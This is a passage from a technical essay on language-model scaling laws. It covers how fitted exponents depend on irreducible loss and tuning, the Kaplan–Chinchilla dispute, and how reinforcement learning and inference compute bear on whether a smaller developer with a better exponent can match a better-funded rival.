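| 10^17 to 10^21 | 4 | 0.150 to 0.160 | 1.07 |

If the curves crossed at 10^20 FLOP, matching GPT-5 with Kimi K2.5's compute would take an exponent 22% larger. Measurement error alone could produce an apparent improvement that large on a ladder spanning two orders of magnitude of compute, but not on one spanning four. Real ladders have more than three compute budgets, which helps average out random noise but not the effects of poor tuning, which can cause errors far larger than 0.01 nats.

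### How a wrong irreducible loss changes the exponent

Many teams assume a value for E or use the one their fitting program produces, and the exponent they get depends heavily on that value. On the same curve, whose true E is 1.7, the losses at 10^18, 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP are 3.435, 2.914 and 2.550 nats. The table shows what happens if a developer subtracts different values of E from these losses and draws a power law through the first and last points.

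| Assumed E | Fitted α | Error at 10^19 FLOP (nats) | Predicted loss at 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.133 | +0.011 | 1.81 |
| 1.7 | 0.155 | 0 | 1.90 |
| 1.9 | 0.187 | −0.016 | 2.02 |
| 2.1 | 0.236 | −0.039 | 2.15 |

Raising E from 1.7 to 2.1 increases the exponent by half, the whole improvement that the worked example requires, with no change in the measurements. Developers could spot the worst of these fits from the error at 10^19 FLOP, but an error of 0.016 nats is easy to miss. The higher exponent also comes with a worse predicted loss, so developers should compare the losses that the two fits predict at the budget they care about, not just the exponents.

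This has happened with real exponents. Kaplan and colleagues reported 0.057 for loss against compute, while Hoffmann and colleagues' data give 0.155 to 0.178. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* simulated training runs from Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, then fitted them as Kaplan and colleagues had, using small models, leaving out the constant E and not counting embedding parameters (the table of numbers that represents the vocabulary). This gave an exponent of 0.066 to 0.069, so most of the apparent threefold difference came from the analysis.

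The choice of E can also change which design appears to scale better. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compared transformers with normalisation layers before each block (pre-norm) and after it (post-norm). When each design had its own E, the fitted curves predicted that post-norm would eventually overtake pre-norm, at scales beyond those tested, but with a shared E pre-norm stayed ahead. Lourie and colleagues chose pre-norm because it was easier to tune and scaled better over the sizes they had measured. Other researchers had reached the same conclusion years earlier, after nearly three years of larger experiments and theory.

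For two methods trained on the same text with the same information, a shared E is the better default, because the randomness of the text does not depend on the method. If a claim holds only when each method has its own E, it needs a larger run to support it.

### Tuning

Tuning matters more than any other step, according to Lourie and colleagues. They fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the predictions at 268 million, varying how many combinations of settings they tried at each size. With 4 combinations, no scaling law was visible, and with 16 the results were still too noisy to fit. A law appeared with 64 but extrapolated poorly, and it was accurate only with 256.

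Small models need so many attempts because few settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A researcher who tries four random combinations has about a 28% chance of getting that close with the small model and a 73% chance with the large one. If a token averages four characters, 0.1 bits per character is about 0.3 nats per token.

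A poorly tuned ladder therefore tends to have too high a loss at the bottom and roughly the right loss at the top, which makes the fitted curve too steep. With E fixed at 1.7, an excess of 0.2 nats at 10^18 FLOP that disappears by 10^20 raises the fitted exponent from its true value of 0.155 to 0.179. An excess of 0.5 nats raises it to 0.21, 1.35 times the true value. Porian and colleagues saw effects of this size at small budgets, where shortening the warm-up (the early period when the learning rate rises) and tuning the other settings each lowered the loss by up to 0.5 nats. Neither change made much difference at large budgets.

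A new method that nobody yet knows how to tune can thus seem to scale better than a well-tuned transformer. An untuned baseline can create the same illusion, because its curve flattens if the developer reuses small-model settings for larger models.

Small models take so little compute to train that a developer can tune them thoroughly. When data grows in proportion to model size, one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million or 65,536 runs with 4 million. Lourie and colleagues also found that the effective number of settings that matter falls to about one as models grow. In their analysis, the expected error shrinks as M^(−2/γ), where M is the number of random attempts and γ is the effective number of settings. Doubling the attempts halves the error when γ is 2 and cuts it to a quarter when γ is 1. A developer should therefore make most of its attempts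 on the smallest models, since it needs only a few on the largest.

They also recommend using a few well-separated model sizes rather than many close together. For the pre-norm comparison they used three, fitting the curves at 4 and 34 million parameters and checking them at 134 million.

How well a curve extrapolates is a test of tuning. Of Porian and colleagues' experiments, only the fully tuned one was extrapolated well by a power law with an irreducible loss. A single larger run of about 8 × 10^19 FLOP, three times the largest budget on their ladder, then matched the predicted trend.

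### The Kaplan–Chinchilla disagreement

The best-known error in scaling laws arose from several of these problems at once. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that compute-optimal model size grows as C^0.73, so a developer with ten times the compute should train a model 5.4 times as large on 1.9 times as much text. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' exponent of 0.5, both should grow about 3.2 times. Developers followed Kaplan's rule for some years and trained very large models on too little text.

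Porian and colleagues reproduced the earlier result and then removed its causes one at a time, in more than 900 training runs with models of 5 to 901 million parameters. The table gives the allocation exponent after each step on one of their two datasets.

| Step | Allocation exponent |
|---|---|
| Reproduce Kaplan and colleagues' method | 0.84 |
| Count the compute in the model's final layer | 0.71 |
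| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Match the decay of the learning rate to each run's length | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimizer for each size, with a constant learning rate | 0.50 |

The starting value is above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues' uncorrected exponent was 0.88, and they reached 0.73 by adjusting for batch size.

The final layer turns the model's internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving it out of the count understates the compute by about 10% for larger models and by up to 90% for the smallest. The warm-up lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model size, so some small models reached their best allocation before it ended. These models needed extra text to get past it, which made larger models look less dependent on text than they are.

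*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* reached a similar conclusion mostly by calculation. It started from Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, excluded embedding parameters from model size, and considered only models in the earlier study's range, which gave an allocation exponent of 0.74 to 0.78. In a small experiment with models of 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters, the exponent was 0.49 counting all parameters and 0.74 excluding embeddings.

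The calculation explains the adjusted figure of 0.73 without referring to warm-up. Porian and colleagues give a fuller account, which explains the whole change from the original figure, but parameter counting comes first in both.

Leaving embeddings out of the parameter count can also distort the loss exponent. Under the paper's formula for embedding size, and with 20 tokens per parameter, this would lower a true exponent of 0.155 to about 0.127 on a ladder from 10^16 to 10^18 FLOP, and to 0.149 on one from 10^18 to 10^20. A developer can therefore appear to have made progress if it counts all parameters for its own method but compares the result with an older exponent that excludes embeddings. In Lourie and colleagues' experiments, six ways of counting parameters all gave usable scaling laws, so either convention can work if both methods use it.

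Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected a different cause, the learning-rate schedule. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training. Kaplan and colleagues' schedule lasted 131 billion tokens, but the best runs at these budgets used fewer than 10 billion, so the learning rate hardly fell. Correcting this barely changed the allocation exponent, but it lowered the loss, and by more at larger budgets. So if only the new method's runs have schedules that match their length, its curve will look steeper even if the method is no better.

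Switching to Hoffmann and colleagues' rule saves more compute at larger scales, but it does not change the underlying law. A model of a given size trained on a given amount of text still has the same loss.

A developer can check for this kind of gain by fitting each method's loss as a function of model size and amount of training data. If both methods have the same exponents for model size and data, a steeper compute curve comes from dividing compute better between the two, which a rival can copy by changing its model size and amount of data.

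### The error in Chinchilla's own fit

Hoffmann and colleagues' recommendation has held up, but one of the three methods behind it contained a mistake. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed 245 of the original results from the positions and colours of points in a published chart, excluded five outliers and refitted the same formula.

| Constant | Original fit | Refit (standard error) |
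|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss, E | 1.69 | 1.82 (0.03) |
| Exponent for model size | 0.339 | 0.348 (0.02) |
| Exponent for data | 0.285 | 0.366 (0.02) |
| Compute exponent, α, from the two above | 0.155 | 0.178 |

The original fitting program stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the training runs instead of adding them up, as one of the paper's lead authors confirmed. The paper also rounded the data exponent from 0.285 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

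One warning sign was a confidence interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the allocation exponent. An interval that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs, and Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500. The fit also implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although they trained Chinchilla on 20. The refit gives about 20, which agrees with their other two methods.

Using that ratio would have done little harm in practice, because loss changes slowly near the best allocation. The refitted formula implies that training with 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's budget would take about 17% more compute than the best allocation to reach the same loss.

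The effect on the exponent is larger. Refitting the same experiments raises the compute exponent by 15% without any new method, and the higher exponent again comes with a higher E. Halving the reducible loss would take about 50 times the compute with the new exponent, compared with about 90 times with the old one. The matching condition still holds if both exponents come from the same fitting procedure, because it depends only on their ratio.

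### How far to trust a good fit

Even a correct fitting program leaves a lot of uncertainty. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) ran the standard fitting procedure on four published ladders, then searched for other curves that fitted each ladder's data at least as well. They extended these curves to 300 times the largest training budget. Depending on the ladder, the most optimistic and most pessimistic curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach the same loss.

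Better optimization removes part of this spread, since the standard fits had errors 2% to 180% above the lowest possible. But in an artificial example, two fits within 1% of the lowest possible error differed 75-fold in the compute they predicted. Mlodozeniec and Frei offer an algorithm that finds the full range of good fits. It divides the space of possible constants into boxes, calculates the lowest error that any curve in a box could have, and discards the boxes that can't contain a good fit.

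Marin's forecast extrapolated about as far and was accurate to 0.2%. The two results are compatible, because the range covers every curve the data cannot rule out, and the best-fitting curve may still be close to the truth. One success is not enough to show how often the best fit is that close. A small developer with a ladder ending at 10^21 FLOP and a final run of 10^24 would extrapolate 1,000-fold, further than either study did. The intermediate run at 10^22 reduces this to 100-fold.

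The true curve may also bend above the fitted range. A training collection mixes sources such as web text, code and mathematics, which models learn at different rates. Loss on the quickly learned sources falls early, so the slower ones then account for most of the remaining loss. In Zhao and Ren's analysis, the effective exponent for data therefore falls as the amount of text grows, even if the developer mixes the sources in the best proportions. This lowers α as well, so an estimate from small runs would be too high. If the old and new methods bend equally, the comparison between them still holds, but small runs can't establish that they do.

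Zhao and Ren mainly study drift in the allocation exponent. They prove that it stays constant when model size and data each contribute a single power law to the loss, and that it can drift when either contributes several with different exponents. Leaving settings unchanged as models grow produces a similar drift unrelated to the data, and their method separates the two. When Zhao and Ren applied their corrections to Hoffmann and colleagues' runs, the exponent estimated from small models fell from 0.67 to 0.56 or 0.53, and the extra loss from poor allocation at high compute fell by 57% or 76%.

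They also warn against using a more flexible formula to fit a bend. Over a narrow range of small runs, two power laws with similar exponents are almost indistinguishable, so if a formula contains both, slight noise in the data leads to large errors in its predictions at scale.

### Two opposite mistakes

A small developer can trust a method whose gain vanishes at scale, or discard one whose gain appears only at scale. It can guard against both errors by calculating the compute-equivalent gain at several budgets and checking how the gain changes as compute increases, as well as how large it is.

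Suppose a method has a gain of 3 at 10^17 FLOP and 1.5 at 10^21. It looks useful at every scale the developer has tested, but if the trend continues, the gain at 10^24 will be about 0.9, making the new method slightly worse than the old one. The developer would discover the mistake only after spending its whole budget on the final run. In one of the optimizer studies, Muon's advantage over AdamW also shrank with scale, from 1.4 to 1.1.

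A developer can also make the opposite mistake of dropping a method that scales better, and it will then have no evidence that it was wrong. If it tests the worked example's new method only at 10^18 FLOP, where the method needs ten times as much compute as the old one, it will probably drop it. If it also tests at 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP, it will see the disadvantage shrink from about 30-fold to about 3-fold and have a reason to continue.

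That reason is weaker if the developer can't afford to test beyond the crossing point, because it must then extrapolate both the exponent and the crossing. Suppose the ladder ends at 10^18 FLOP, where the new method needs ten times as much compute as the old one. If the new exponent is 1.5 times the old one, the curves cross at 10^20 FLOP. If it is 1.3 times, they cross at about 2 × 10^21, and if it is 1.7 times, at about 3 × 10^19.

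A developer with 10^24 FLOP needs an exponent ratio of 1.75 for the latest crossing, or 1.44 for the earliest, to match a rival with 10^26 FLOP. A method with a ratio of 1.3 would fall well short, and one with a ratio of 1.7 would succeed comfortably. A short ladder of training runs can easily leave an uncertainty of 0.2 either way, which is enough to leave the outcome open. One run with each method at 10^22 FLOP would together take 2% of the developer's budget and show directly whether the curves have crossed.

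## Whether matching the loss means matching the model

A successful test would show only that a smaller developer's model predicts text as well as a larger developer's. People use models to answer questions, write code and finish long tasks, and two models with the same loss can differ in how well they do each of these. The scaling laws discussed so far describe only pretraining, the long first stage of training on text. Developers use a growing share of their compute for later stages, which have their own scaling laws.

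### From loss to test scores

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, use a simple model of how loss affects accuracy. Suppose a task requires T correct tokens in a row. If R is the reducible loss, the model gets each token right with a probability of about e^(−R), so its accuracy on the whole task is

accuracy = e^(−R·T)

On the curve used throughout, R is 0.20 nats at 10^24 FLOP and 0.10 at 10^26. The table shows what that difference is worth.

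| Correct tokens needed in a row | Accuracy at 10^24 FLOP | Accuracy at 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 90% |
| 10 | 13% | 37% |
| 30 | 0.2% | 5% |

A tenth of a nat of loss matters little for a one-word answer but a lot for a long one. This is a crude model, because most real tasks accept many wordings and a good language model can correct its own mistakes.

Test scores nevertheless follow a formula of the same form. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and scored them on twelve common tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. With a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, the negative logarithm of accuracy fell as a power of training compute, with a different coefficient and exponent for each test. For multiple-choice tests,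 they first subtracted the score expected from random guessing.

Researchers usually forecast a test score by predicting the loss from compute, then the score from the loss. Krajewski and colleagues instead predicted the score directly from compute. They fitted both kinds of formula to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and used them to predict the scores of larger runs. The direct formula was off by 1.5 percentage points on average, and the two-step methods by more than 4. They attribute the difference to errors in the first step, which the second step amplifies. A 50% better exponent for loss need not mean a 50% better exponent for any particular test, so a developer with a new method should fit test scores as well as loss on its ladder of training runs.

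What a model can do also depends on its training text. When Krajewski and colleagues trained the same models only on C4, a dataset of web text, accuracy on general questions still rose predictably, but the models did no better than chance on code and mathematics. Two developers' models could therefore have the same loss on web text even if only one of them could program.

### Equal loss, unequal skills

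Even on the same text, a method can lower the loss without improving every skill. Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, trained mixture-of-experts models on 125 billion tokens and varied the number of experts. With the number of experts used per token held fixed, adding experts steadily lowered the loss and raised scores on trivia questions and sentence completion. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose up to a point but could then fall while the loss kept improving.

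Among models with the same training loss, those that used more compute per token did better at mathematics. Neither reinforcement learning nor extra compute at inference removed the difference. A smaller developer whose new method lowers the loss mainly by helping the model store more facts could therefore match the larger developer's loss and still have a model that is worse at reasoning.

The mismatch can also favour the smaller developer. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) studied looped transformers, which pass the text through the same layers more than once. A 12-layer model looped twice scored 34.3 on mathematics problems, compared with 29.3 for an ordinary 24-layer model. The looped model had half the parameters but a higher loss, so a developer that judged methods only by loss would have rejected it.

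An average loss also combines losses on different kinds of text, which fall at different rates as compute increases. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, trained 255 models with 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP. On one of their three datasets, the loss on humanities questions fell from 3.16 to 1.61 over that range, while the loss on science and engineering questions fell from 2.45 to 1.56. On another, small models predicted Nigerian English better than Singaporean English, but models trained with more than about 6 × 10^19 FLOP predicted Singaporean English better.

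A better exponent for average loss could come from improvement on only one kind of text. The developer can check this by fitting separate curves for code, mathematics and ordinary prose, which takes almost no extra compute because the models are already trained.

### Catching up without a better exponent

In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach and colleagues argue that a developer with a fixed budget first falls behind and then catches up, without any change in the exponent. Two developers start with the same compute, C₀. Each year, both benefit from cheaper hardware, by a factor g_h, and from better algorithms, by a factor g_a. The larger developer also multiplies its spending by a factor g_i. After t years, the difference in their losses is

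gap = A·[(g_h·g_a)^t·C₀]^(−α) − A·[(g_h·g_a·g_i)^t·C₀]^(−α)

Here C₀ and the amounts that grow from it are effective compute, so an algorithm that halves the compute needed counts as doubling compute. Gundlach and colleagues set g_h at 1.4, g_a at 2.8 and g_i at 3.57. The starting budget is $1,000, which buys about 10^20 FLOP at the price they assume.

At first the larger developer's loss falls faster and the gap widens. But both terms shrink towards zero, so eventually the gap must shrink as well. It is widest after

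t = ln[ln(g_h·g_a·g_i) / ln(g_h·g_a)] / (α·ln g_i)

With these values, the gap peaks at 0.20 nats after 3.3 years, then falls to 0.09 nats after ten years and 0.01 after twenty. By the tenth year, the larger developer is spending about 340,000 times as much as the smaller one.

A larger α brings the peak forward in proportion. If both developers had an exponent 1.5 times as large, the peak would come after 2.2 years. So a discovery that everyone adopted would still help the smaller developer by speeding up the convergence.

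The argument depends heavily on shared algorithmic progress. If the smaller developer gained only from cheaper hardware, while the larger one kept the 2.8-fold yearly improvement in algorithms to itself, the gap would peak at 0.55 nats after almost six years and still be 0.30 nats after twenty. The 2.8 figure comes from Ho and colleagues' estimate of algorithmic progress, much of which appears to depend on scale, so a developer that stays small would gain less from it than one that keeps growing. Fogelson and colleagues accept this but point out that it acts like a higher g_i, which delays convergence without preventing it.

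An ideal observer also needs little text to detect a small gap in loss. Gundlach and colleagues calculate how much ordinary text it would take to tell which of two language models predicts it better, with a 5% chance of error. By their formula, it takes about 13 tokens when the gap is at its peak and about 220 after twenty years. They also doubt that their mathematical model covers reinforcement learning, synthetic data or direct competition, where a small difference in skill can decide who wins.

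### Measures that converge and measures that don't

*Two AI Metrics Diverged*, which shares several authors with the earlier paper, shows that the conclusion depends on the measure of performance. Fogelson and colleagues consider any measure P(C) that rises smoothly with effective compute, or at least never falls. It converges if, for any two yearly growth factors b > a > 1,

P(b^t·C₀) − P(a^t·C₀) → 0 as t grows

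On any measure with an upper limit, such as a test scored from 0 to 100%, the two developers' results converge because both approach the same limit. Loss also converges, because it can't fall below the irreducible loss.

On a measure without an upper limit, the two developers' scores converge only if the measure grows more slowly than log log C, provided its growth is regular enough. The logarithms of the two budgets are roughly t·log b and t·log a, which grow in proportion to time. Taking logarithms again gives two values that differ by a constant, log(log b / log a). A measure that grows exactly as log log C therefore leaves a permanent gap, and the gap can widen if the measure grows faster.

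Very few useful measures grow as slowly as log log C, which rises by only 0.69 between 10^20 and 10^40 FLOP. A measure that gains a fixed number of points for every tenfold increase in compute diverges. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that an Elo rating, the kind of score used to rank chess players, rises this way for agents trained by reinforcement learning.

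Whether chess ability levels off depends on how it is measured. An engine's strength relative to other engines may keep growing with compute for a very long time, but its chance of beating a human can't exceed 100%, and engines running on cheap phones reached that limit long ago.

For language models, Fogelson and colleagues compare accuracy on a fixed test with the length of task a model can complete. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes in half of its attempts. If a task has n steps and the model fails each one with a small probability ε, its chance of finishing is about e^(−ε·n). Halving ε then doubles the length of task it can complete at a given success rate.

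Their illustration starts in March 2023 with two developers at GPT-4's level. The larger one follows METR's trend, in which the time horizon doubles every seven months. The other keeps its budget fixed and moves along the same trend at 0.55 times the speed. The table gives values calculated from their published constants.

| Years after March 2023 | Time horizon, larger developer | Time horizon, fixed budget | Gap in success on one-hour tasks |
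|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 hours | 22 minutes | 22 points |
| 3.5 | 6.3 hours | 58 minutes | 34 points |
| 5 | 37 hours | 2.6 hours | 26 points |
| 10 | 14,000 hours | 67 hours | 3 points |

After ten years the two developers are almost equal on one-hour tasks, but one can complete tasks about 200 times as long as the other can. Fogelson and colleagues call these stylised estimates, and the ten-year figures in particular are extrapolated far beyond the data.

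Which column matters depends on how the model is used. If a developer with a fixed budget waits, it will eventually have a model good enough to transcribe meetings or answer routine questions. A better exponent would get it there sooner. Waiting doesn't help with research projects that take months, or with a contract that goes to whoever has the best model. The smaller developer needs something like a better exponent to compete for those at all.

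The example also suggests that pretraining loss is only part of what lengthens time horizons. If ε fell as C^(−0.155), like the reducible loss, a hundredfold increase in compute would only double the time horizon. Under the growth rates that Fogelson and colleagues assume, METR's trend implies about a ninefold increase in the time horizon for the same increase in effective compute. The difference probably comes partly from compute spent after pretraining, which those growth rates leave out.

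### Reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning (RL) to improve a model at tasks such as mathematics and programming. The model makes many attempts at each problem, a checker scores them, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used 100,000 GPU-hours of RL, equal to 3.75% of its pretraining compute. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that RL compute grew more than tenfold from OpenAI's o1 to o3, with a similar jump from Grok-3 to Grok-4.

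Khatri and colleagues fitted success rates to an S-shaped curve. With R₀ for the starting success rate and R_max for the ceiling, the rate after C units of RL compute is

R = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how sharply the curve rises. The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. In its longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the results up to 100,000.

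A better method can raise the ceiling or help the model reach it faster. Calculating the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in one experiment. Letting the model write longer answers also raised it, though progress was slower at first. Changes to how the training averaged or normalised its scores mainly affected speed. These roles were not fixed, however. Removing any one component from Khatri and colleagues' final recipe mostly affected speed and hardly changed the ceiling.

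A higher ceiling, like a lower irreducible loss in pretraining, is an advantage that a rival can't overcome with more compute. If a smaller developer found a method with a ceiling of 0.61 while its rival kept using one with a ceiling of 0.52, the rival could not catch up by running the old method for longer.

When the ceilings are equal, the benefit of extra compute depends on where the smaller developer is on the curve. With B at about 2, as in the final recipe, a developer at C_mid has made half of the possible gain, and a rival with a hundred times the compute has made nearly all of it. At ten times C_mid, the smaller developer has made about 99% of the gain, so a hundred times more compute can add at most the remaining 1%.

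That limit applies to a fixed model and a fixed set of problems, and a rich developer can change both. With one-sixth of the RL compute, a larger mixture-of-experts model overtook Khatri and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model, and its ceiling was much higher. In *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (2026), the ceiling for agents that operate software rose with the number of apps in their practice environments and with the variety and complexity of the data in them. A formula whose ceiling depended on these features predicted the results of larger runs with an error of 0.03, compared with 0.17 for a formula based only on data quantity. A developer that can pay for more varied environments can therefore keep raising its ceiling.

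The ceilings are uncertain. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, note that a run has to be very long before the curve flattens enough to identify its ceiling. They used a straight line instead, in which each tenfold increase in RL compute adds a fixed number of points. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tried both shapes and found that their forecasts were more reliable for some training problems and tests than for others.

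Shen and colleagues also give the most direct evidence on how pretraining affects RL. They trained small language models on human chess games, then used RL to improve them at chess puzzles, testing 36 combinations of pretraining and RL. Pretraining loss predicted the score after a given amount of RL, which is good news for a developer that matches a rival's loss. Models pretrained on more tokens also gained more from each tenfold increase in RL compute. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern.

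The second finding could be a problem for the smaller developer. In the worked example, it has a hundredth of its rival's compute, so it pretrains on roughly a tenth as many tokens. If the benefit comes from the number of tokens itself, the smaller developer's model will start level with the rival's and then improve more slowly under RL. If the benefit comes from what the model learned from those tokens, a method that learns more from each token should provide the same benefit. Shen and colleagues used only one pretraining method, so their experiments can't separate these two explanations.

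They also found that the best share of the budget for RL increases as the total budget grows. For the 20-million-parameter model, it rose from 5% to 32%. A better pretraining exponent may therefore apply to a smaller share of larger budgets.

RL gains don't always carry over to other kinds of work. Cheng and colleagues trained two models, from the Qwen and Gemma families, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. So a smaller developer could put all its RL compute into one field and compete there, but it would still not match the larger developer's general model.

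Researchers also disagree about whether RL teaches a model anything new. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the RL-trained models usually solved more problems than the original models on the first attempt, but often fewer when both had 1,024 attempts, especially in mathematics. This suggests RL mostly makes a model more likely to use methods it already has. If so, the pretrained model matters more, which helps a developer with a better pretraining exponent.

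But on a planning task that the Qwen model rarely solved, training raised its success within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. Shen and colleagues likewise found that RL brought out correct chess moves that had been almost absent before. I think the evidence favours a mixture of the two effects, in which pretraining determines much, but not all, of what RL can achieve.

### Compute spent on answering

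A developer can also partly replace training compute with inference compute, by letting a model reason for longer or make several attempts at each problem. For programming problems, Krajewski and colleagues fitted the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds as a function of k and training compute. More attempts helped at every scale, and they helped better-trained models more. A weaker model can therefore use extra attempts to match a stronger model's first attempt, but it falls behind again if the stronger model gets extra attempts too.

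Extra attempts are useful only if something can pick out the good ones. In a simplified mathematical model, *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that extra inference compute beats extra training compute when the task is easy enough and the method for scoring answers is accurate. Mathematical proofs and code that can be tested are much easier to score accurately than business advice.

Plans for heavy inference also change how a developer should pretrain. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) argues that when the budget includes many attempts per question, it is best to train a smaller model on more data than the usual rule recommends. This is over-training again, so the matching condition still holds if both developers over-train to the same degree.

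The largest study of inference over long periods comes from ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) set five models to work on 134 tasks in science, software, optimisation, office work, mathematics and games, for at least 12 hours each. The agents could test their work, submit it for scoring and try again. Averaged over all the tasks, the best score so far followed an S-shape in the logarithm of time:

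S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

S_max is the highest score the model approaches, t_mid is the time it takes to reach half of that, and β sets the steepness. The curve explained at least 99.7% of the variation for each model, and curves fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted the rest to within one point. Scores on single tasks rose much less regularly, with long plateaus and sudden jumps. Other S-shaped formulas fitted almost as well, so the result is stronger evidence that scores level off than that they follow this particular equation.

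The agents did learn during a run. On 17 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 reached 43.0 in one continuous 12-hour run, compared with 36.1 for the best of six separate two-hour attempts.

*EdgeBench* also reports that learning speed, measured as the gain in the first two hours, doubled about every three months across successive models released from September 2025 to April 2026. Within a single run, progress slows down. The South China Morning Post's account of the study, *China's ByteDance discovers new scaling law that could sustain AI boom* (Chen, 2026), instead describes the doubling as something agents achieve by working in real environments for long periods.

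The scores still give a rough idea of how far extra time can replace a better model, even though all five models have since been superseded.

| Model | Score after 2 hours | Score after 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 39.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.3 | 31.0 |

Given six times as long, GLM-5.1 slightly beat GPT-5.5's two-hour score but fell short of Opus 4.8's. DeepSeek-V4-Pro needed between six and eight hours to pass GPT-5.4's two-hour score. Extra time closed some of the gaps between models, but the weaker model needed several times as long, and the gap closed only when the better model stopped early. Time is also an imperfect measure of compute, because the models differ in size and speed.

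These curves level off partly because scores have a maximum, and some formulas level off by design. *AIRA_2* (2026), a study of agents that do AI research, predicts scores from the number of agents and their working time. Its formula must approach 100 as either one grows. A good fit to such a formula over a limited range can't show that a larger inference budget eventually stops helping. The larger budget may still make longer or harder tasks possible.

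### If the larger developer also spends more after pretraining

A better pretraining exponent does help with the later stages, because it gives the smaller developer a smaller model. If the new method in the worked example divides compute between model size and data in the usual way, the smaller developer's model has about a tenth as many parameters as a model with the same loss trained on 100 times the compute. The compute needed to generate a token is proportional to the number of parameters, so the smaller model takes about a tenth as much compute to run.

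That saving also applies to RL, because much of RL is generating attempts. If the larger developer also has 100 times as much compute for RL and inference, it can generate only about 10 times as many tokens as the smaller developer. On Shen and colleagues' straight line, its advantage from RL would be the improvement from one tenfold increase instead of two. On Khatri and colleagues' S-shaped curve, it might gain almost nothing over the smaller developer if the smaller developer were already well past the midpoint.

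The smaller developer's model uses less compute per token, but it may reason worse as a result. Nakamura and colleagues found that among models with the same loss, those that used less compute per token reasoned worse. The larger developer can also reduce the compute needed to run its own models, by over-training them or by training a small model to imitate a large one.

Serving customers is a separate problem. A developer with a hundredth of its rival's compute for serving could answer about a tenth as many requests of the same length if its model took a tenth as much compute to run. That may be enough for a research lab with a few demanding users, but it is too little to replace the larger company in the market.

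A better exponent alone can therefore give the smaller developer a model that predicts text as well as its rival's and takes less compute to run. To match the rival's finished product, the developer also needs enough RL compute to get most of the available gain, equally varied practice environments, and a way to compete on tasks where the rival has the compute to make many more attempts. Matching the product is plausible even with a hundredfold difference in spending in fields where a checker can score answers automatically and success has a clear upper limit. For open-ended work lasting weeks or months, the larger developer would probably keep an advantage even if the two pretrained models had the same loss.

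## Whether the larger developer can adopt the method

The smaller developer stays level with the larger one only while the larger one uses the old method. If the larger developer adopts the new method too, it regains its lead, and by some measures the lead is larger than before.

In the worked example, the larger developer has a budget of 10^26 FLOP, the smaller one has 10^24, and the curves cross at 10^20. With the new method's exponent of 0.233, the smaller developer reaches a reducible loss of 0.100 nats, the same as the larger developer reaches with the old method. If the larger developer also adopts the new method, its reducible loss falls to 0.034 nats. The table also shows the outcomes if both developers keep the old method and if both adopt a method that needs 100 times less compute at every scale.

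| Method that both developers use | Smaller developer's reducible loss | Larger developer's reducible loss | Ratio | Gap (nats) | Lead in old-method compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old method | 0.204 | 0.100 | 2.0 | 0.104 | 100 |
| Constant gain of 100 | 0.100 | 0.049 | 2.0 | 0.051 | 100 |
| New exponent | 0.100 | 0.034 | 2.9 | 0.066 | 1,000 |

If both developers adopt a method that improves only the constant, the effect is the same as multiplying both compute budgets by the same number. The ratio of their reducible losses stays at k^α, where k is the ratio of their compute budgets. If the method improves the exponent, the developer with more compute benefits more. With a 100-fold compute gap, the ratio of reducible losses rises from 100^0.155 to 100^0.233, and a tenfold increase in compute removes 41% of the reducible loss instead of 30%.

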